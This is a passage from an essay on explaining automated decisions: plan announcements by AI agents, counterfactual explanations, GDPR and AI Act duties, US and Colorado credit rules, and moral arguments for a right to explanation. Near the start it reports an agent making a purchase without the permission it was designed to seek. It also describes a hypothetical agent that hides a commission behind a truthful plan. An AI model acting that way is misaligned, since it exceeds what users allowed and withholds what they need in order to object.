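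The case for previews rests more on arguments like these than on trials with users. Desai and Riedl call the timing of explanations an open area of research, and they report no experiment testing their own proposal. They do describe an incident from ordinary use. OpenAI designed its agent Operator to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but a *Washington Post* reporter found in 2025 that it had bought him a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and taxes, without asking. A preview is useless if the agent skips it, but an agent that asks about everything saves the user little work. The experiment suggested earlier for car passengers would work equally well for purchases.

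### Does announcing a plan explain it?

An announcement can accurately predict an action without explaining it. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user asks for a record player for less than 450 dollars. The agent chooses one for 350, although another shop sells the same model for 300, because the agent's company earns a commission from the first shop. "I am going to buy this record player for 350 dollars" would be a true prediction, and the user might well approve the purchase, but it would leave out the commission, which the user needs to know about in order to object. Desai and Riedl make the same distinction when they compare their proposal with earlier work in which a robot displays its plan so that a person can suggest a different one. The display shows what the robot will do but gives no justification.

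When the agent does give its reasons, they explain its choice of plan, which it has already made. If the user cancels the order, the purchase will never happen, but the agent will still have chosen the more expensive shop because of the commission. The bank that promises our applicant a loan next year has no such choice to explain, because it has not yet decided anything about her next application. An explained plan combines an ordinary explanation of a choice with a prediction that the agent will act on it, and Hempel and Oppenheim would say that the two can have the same logical form.

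This works only if the announced plan guides what the agent does. Like a chain of thought, the plan is text written before the action, which does not guarantee that it affects the action. Comparing the plan with the action that follows would show whether the prediction was true, but testing the reasons would require changing the instructions. If the agent chose the expensive courier because of the urgency and the missing price limit, it should choose a cheaper one when the user adds a limit of 50 dollars. Announcing a 150-dollar delivery without reasons gives no basis for predicting that choice. The simulatability test therefore separates an explained plan from a bare announcement, even if both describe the next action equally well.

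Michael also considers systems that explain several possible decisions and leave the choice to a person, such as a program that advises a town on how often to collect rubbish from a neighbourhood. It suggests keeping two collections a week because that is the usual number, having three because the residents produce more rubbish than others, or having one because they are behind with their fees. The town can adopt only one of these, so at least two of the arguments concern decisions that nobody will make. The arguments give reasons for doing something rather than explain why somebody did it, though they may still contain explanations of existing facts, such as why this neighbourhood is a candidate for more collections than those nearby.

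Giving such reasons can also change whether they are true. The argument for three collections includes a prediction that the neighbourhood will go on producing more rubbish than others. Michael points out that residents who see the truck more often may throw more away, which would make the prediction come true even if it would otherwise have been wrong. Or the extra traffic may annoy them so much that they produce less, and a prediction that would have been right turns out wrong.

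## Legal duties to explain before and after a decision

The law may require a bank to give our applicant reasons. Legislators have had to decide when a company owes people an explanation and what that explanation must contain. Some duties arise as soon as a company collects somebody's data, while others arise only after it has turned her down. The laws below do not use the words "counterfactual" or "prefactual", so whether such statements would satisfy them is mostly a matter of interpretation.

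### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018. The leading ruling on what it requires companies to reveal about automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted a few short passages of the regulation.

Article 13 applies when our applicant fills in the bank's form, and Article 14 when the bank gets her data from somebody else, such as a credit agency. If the bank decides automatically, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for her. Article 15 lets her request the same information after a refusal in March, or in October while she is planning her next application, if the bank still holds her data.

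Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The bank can still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with her, if the law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Where it relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation, but under Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs, people should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties by themselves.

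In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities advised companies to illustrate the envisaged consequences with "real, tangible examples". They suggested that a motor insurer that monitors how its customers drive could offer an app that compares fictional drivers, including one who accelerates fast and brakes at the last minute, and gives tips on driving habits that lower the premium. A bank could similarly describe an invented customer with the neighbour's income and debt who would not get a loan.

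The authorities evidently think that examples of hypothetical decisions can help a company meet its duty of notice. Such examples serve two of the three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for explanations, because they help people understand the system and get a better result from it. They cannot serve the third aim, helping people contest a decision, because no decision has been made yet. They also only supplement the information about the logic involved, so a bank could not publish the example of the invented customer without the rule.

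### The dispute of 2017

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that these provisions entitle people only to general information. They distinguished explanations of "system functionality", or how a system works in general, from explanations of a specific decision, which give the reasons and circumstances behind one person's result. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision (ex ante) from those given after it (ex post). They held that an ex ante explanation can logically cover only system functionality, because nobody can know the reasons for a decision before it exists. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* makes the same claim.

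Their reading of the regulation depends partly on this claim. Companies must give notice under Articles 13 and 14 before they decide anything, so the notice can only be general. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, including "envisaged" consequences, which lie in the future. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that our applicant is entitled to no more information if she asks after a refusal than if she asks before one. They added that Recital 71 is not binding, and that the legislators had considered including a right to explanation in the binding text but left it out. They called what remained a "right to be informed" and recommended that legislators add a right to explanation.

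Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, who is rarely a programmer, and that it should at least help her to use her other rights. A general description of credit scoring would hardly help our applicant to contest a refusal. They also rejected the sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most automated systems return the same output for the same input, so anyone with an adequate description of the system who knows the inputs can work out the specific decision.

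The loan formula supports Selbst and Powles, since it already shows in October how our applicant's own figures would count in March. But it does not show that the bank has to explain this to her in advance. A bank with a readable formula can print it on the application form and let her do the sum, but a bank with a neural network would have to run her figures for her, and nothing in Article 13 clearly requires that. Selbst and Powles have a stronger argument about Article 15. Even the word "envisaged" suits a request made after a refusal, because the refusal may have later consequences, such as making other lenders more cautious.

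### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The dispute reached the Court of Justice after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

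In 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough to CK. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, thought the company had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing more. She challenged the council in a second court, which asked the Court of Justice what Article 15 requires. CK could demand an explanation from the scoring company as well as from the operator because of an earlier case, SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Court held in that case, in 2023, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

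On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it gave them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court argued mainly from the purpose of the right, since people cannot properly contest an automated decision under Article 22 unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court cited Recital 71 in support but derived the right from Article 15, which is binding, so the fact that recitals are not binding is no longer enough to reject the right.

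The ruling contradicts Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's reading of Article 15, but their reading of Articles 13 and 14 may still be correct. The Court repeated an earlier statement that the right of access "forms a whole" with the duties of notice, but it ruled only on Article 15, and a bank cannot describe the procedure it "actually applied" to our applicant before it has applied one. The most natural inference is that the bank must clearly describe its procedure to her before it decides, and afterwards explain how that procedure led to her result.

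The expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive much more than she had. His list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. To let her check this, he also wanted her to see the scores the same rule had produced during the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice did not adopt his list. Although the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it, the Court held that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible.

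Our bank could probably include its simple formula in an explanation. The bank with the neural network could not satisfy the Court with a list of weights. If that bank objected that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it would have to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

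### Whether a counterfactual is enough

The judgment contains one sentence about hypothetical data. For profiling of the kind CK had undergone, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". Wachter and colleagues call this kind of explanation counterfactual. The bank could find the figures for it with their search method or by trial runs.

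The sentence allows a national court to accept such an explanation, but does not require the court to accept it or companies to offer one. The rest of the judgment also requires an explanation to let the person understand which of her data the company used. The counterfactual about income alone would not show our applicant that the bank had used her debt.

Several counterfactuals would tell her more than one would. If the bank adds that she would also have passed with 10,000 euros less debt, she knows that both amounts mattered. She can also work out that, for figures close to hers, a euro of income counted for as much as two euros of debt. The Court referred to the extent to which a variation in the data would have changed the result, which suggests this kind of information more than a single altered case. Such information would also partly supply the generalisation that White and d'Avila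 Garcez found missing from counterfactuals, though the Court did not discuss theories of explanation and may not have intended that.

The words "actually applied" also limit which explanations the bank can give. If the bank reported reasons from LIME that played no part in the network's decision, it would have explained a procedure that it did not apply. The ruling does not forbid post hoc methods, but a bank that uses one seems to need evidence that the explanation is true of the network. In CK's case, the company's explanation included a very good score, so it did not fit the refusal it was supposed to explain. The Court held that the company would have to account for the difference between that score and the one behind the refusal.

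The Court described contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right, and a company can defeat that purpose by choosing true counterfactuals badly. In Baron's example, a dishonest bank mentions income and savings to Alex but not his race, which also affected the result. If a court accepted those counterfactuals as sufficient, Alex could not make his strongest objection. Mistakes in the record are easier to catch because Article 15 separately entitles people to see the data about them. Our applicant could find an outdated debt in that data without any explanation of the formula.

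The Court did not mention the aim of getting a better decision next time. A prefactual alone, such as a promise that 45,000 euros will be enough next year, would not satisfy Article 15 after a refusal, because it does not explain the refusal. An adequate counterfactual about March would also give the applicant the same figure for planning, without the bank promising to keep its rule. The neighbour has a weaker claim, because the bank has made no decision about him that it could have to explain.

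### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, contains its own right to explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

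Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. Suppose a clerk at the bank sees our applicant's score of 5, reads a note from the branch manager and then refuses her. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply because the clerk made the decision, but under the SCHUFA ruling they might if he relied heavily on the score. Article 86 would entitle her to know what part the score played and what other factors counted. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is mainly useful for mixed decisions like this one.

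The phrase "the decision taken" excludes the neighbour and next year's application. A counterfactual about March would help explain the score, but it would not tell the applicant whether the clerk had followed the score or the note, so it could hardly be enough by itself. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says explanations under Article 86 should enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, Article 86 will serve the same aims as Article 15 of the GDPR, which are to help people understand and contest decisions.

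It is hard to tell whether Article 86 of the AI Act, the right to explanation, applies yet. The copy of the original text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to the law firm COBALT, postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as assessing creditworthiness until 2 December 2027. But the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to explanation in Chapter IX, and the changes to the timetable do not mention it.

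Judging from the structure of the act, Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a bank could dispute its practical effect. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so the bank could argue that no such system exists in law until December 2027. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems that are in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If the exemption extends to Article 86, a private bank that keeps its old model may never have to explain it under this article. For now, our applicant would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

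### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before anyone spoke of explainable AI. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, a lender that rejects an applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must also tell her which agency supplied it, so that she can check the report and dispute errors. Both acts were still in force in May 2026, when Colorado passed a law that refers to the notices they require.

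Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders who reject an applicant to give the principal reasons, not just say that she did not reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary suggests ways to find those reasons when a scoring system made the decision. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

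Suppose our bank is American and uses this method. The applicant received 8 points for her income and lost 3 for her debt. If customers who only just passed typically received 9 and lost 3, the bank's notice will cite her income as the reason. If they typically received 8 and lost 2, it will cite her debt, although she and the formula are the same. The foil, in Miller's sense, is a group of real customers whose applications succeeded, and the reason she is given depends on who they are. The results of Wachter and colleagues' search can similarly depend on other customers.

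The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against somebody, so a lender may simply write "length of residence" in the notice. The applicant can check that reason and perhaps contest it. She also has a rough idea of what to improve, but she does not learn whether she needs another month at her address or another five years. A counterfactual would be much more useful for planning, but it would probably satisfy the duty only if it also identified the principal reasons for the refusal, because the smallest change that reverses a decision need not involve all of them. A prefactual would not satisfy the duty, because the lender must give its reasons for what it has already done.

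### Colorado's new law

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. On 14 May 2026, a few weeks before that law was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement with lighter duties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as lending, employment, housing and education. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

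The law sets one duty before the decision and another after it. Before a company uses such technology on somebody, it must tell her so and explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough. The notice does not have to describe how the technology works, so this duty is less demanding than Article 13 of the GDPR. Our applicant would learn from the notice that a program will assess her but not that it will double her income, so she could not plan or understand much from it.

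If the decision goes against her, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language. It must also tell her how to request further details, such as the program's version number and the types and sources of the data it used. She can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, to the extent this is commercially reasonable. These provisions mainly help her contest the decision. They do not require the company to say what would have changed the result, and a counterfactual alone would not satisfy them, because the company would still have to describe the technology's role.

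The person who reviews the decision must have access to the "principal factors" behind the program's output. The text of the law does not give the applicant this right, though the state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 clarifying what companies must disclose. Lenders must also comply with the federal acts, so a refused borrower should learn the principal reasons anyway. Colorado accepts a single notice if it meets both sets of requirements. Someone whom an employer turns down is not entitled to a federal notice of this kind.

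In Colorado, a health-care organisation that uses automated technology to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance must describe the decision, the technology's role and the types of information used. It can do so in a general disclosure in advance or in a notice within 30 days of turning the patient down. Colorado's legislators thus accept information given before a decision in place of information given after it. This works because the types of data a hospital uses are the same before and after it decides. However, a general disclosure cannot include the figures that led to one patient's refusal.

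The law also covers updates to the program, which can make earlier advice false. Developers must notify the companies that use their programs of material updates, and those companies must keep records for at least three years after a decision. The records may include which version of the program they used. If a bank refuses an applicant in March and installs a new version in April, such a record helps her contest the refusal. But the bank has no duty to tell applicants about the update, so these rules do not help someone who has spent a year working towards the old threshold.

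### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Legislators could widen or repeal any of these duties, so philosophers have asked whether people have a right to an explanation regardless of the law. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases such a right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People live under institutions they did not choose and cannot easily leave. To look after their own interests, they need to know the rules well enough to plan and to be able to challenge a decision when the rules are unfair or wrongly applied.

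This argument supports explanations both before a decision, when people plan, and after it, when they may challenge it. In October, our applicant needs to know how income and debt count so that she can decide whether to ask for a pay rise or pay off part of her loan. Even the neighbour has a claim to an explanation if he is wondering whether to apply. Vredenburgh is concerned with explanations of both what the rules are and what justifies them, but the bank's formula provides only the rules.

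Her argument is the strongest moral support for explaining decisions in advance, but it does not require a company to work out hypothetical cases for everyone who asks. Where the rule is readable, publishing it may be enough. The case for individual prefactuals is stronger where the rule is a neural network, because people cannot plan under a rule they cannot apply to themselves. A bank might reply that people will exploit what they learn, such as by moving a debt into a relative's name before they apply. That is a reason to be careful about inputs that are easy to disguise, but a poor reason to hide that the bank rewards people for actually paying off their debts.

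Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge defend a right to an explanation after the event. Their argument in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022) starts from informed consent. When our applicant lets the bank use her data, neither she nor the bank can foresee everything a learning system will do with it, so her consent would be worth very little if it were complete when she signed. Kim and Routledge therefore treat consent as an assurance of trust in a transaction that is still incomplete. She accepts some uncertainty at the start, and the bank owes her an explanation later, when she can see what it has done.

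This argument explains well why a general notice on an application form cannot replace an account of the refusal. It gives the neighbour no claim to an explanation, because he has not entrusted the bank with anything. It is also less convincing where consent plays little part. An applicant who needs a loan and finds that every bank uses similar software has hardly chosen to trust one of them, and a public authority may be able to assess her without her agreement. Vredenburgh's argument suits such cases better because it does not depend on consent.

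Elanor Taylor doubts that a right to explanation can give its defenders what they want. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), she draws on the philosophy of explanation to argue that the kind of explanation people have moral reasons to want is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. For a bank, this could mean checking how often it refuses people who would have repaid and whether it refuses some groups more often than others with similar finances.

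Her doubts apply most strongly to the bank with the neural network. A list of influential inputs does not explain why the applicant's debt should matter so much, and the network may contain no reason that a person would recognise as a justification. Her doubts apply less to the readable formula, which the bank chose and can be asked to defend. The Court of Justice also required only an intelligible account of the procedure that led to the result, which is less than a justification.

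Judging by outcomes would reveal some faults that individual explanations miss. For example, a study of the bank's lending could reveal a badly chosen threshold that true counterfactuals would leave hidden. But our applicant could not learn from good overall results that the bank had counted a debt she had already repaid, or how much more she needs to earn by next March.
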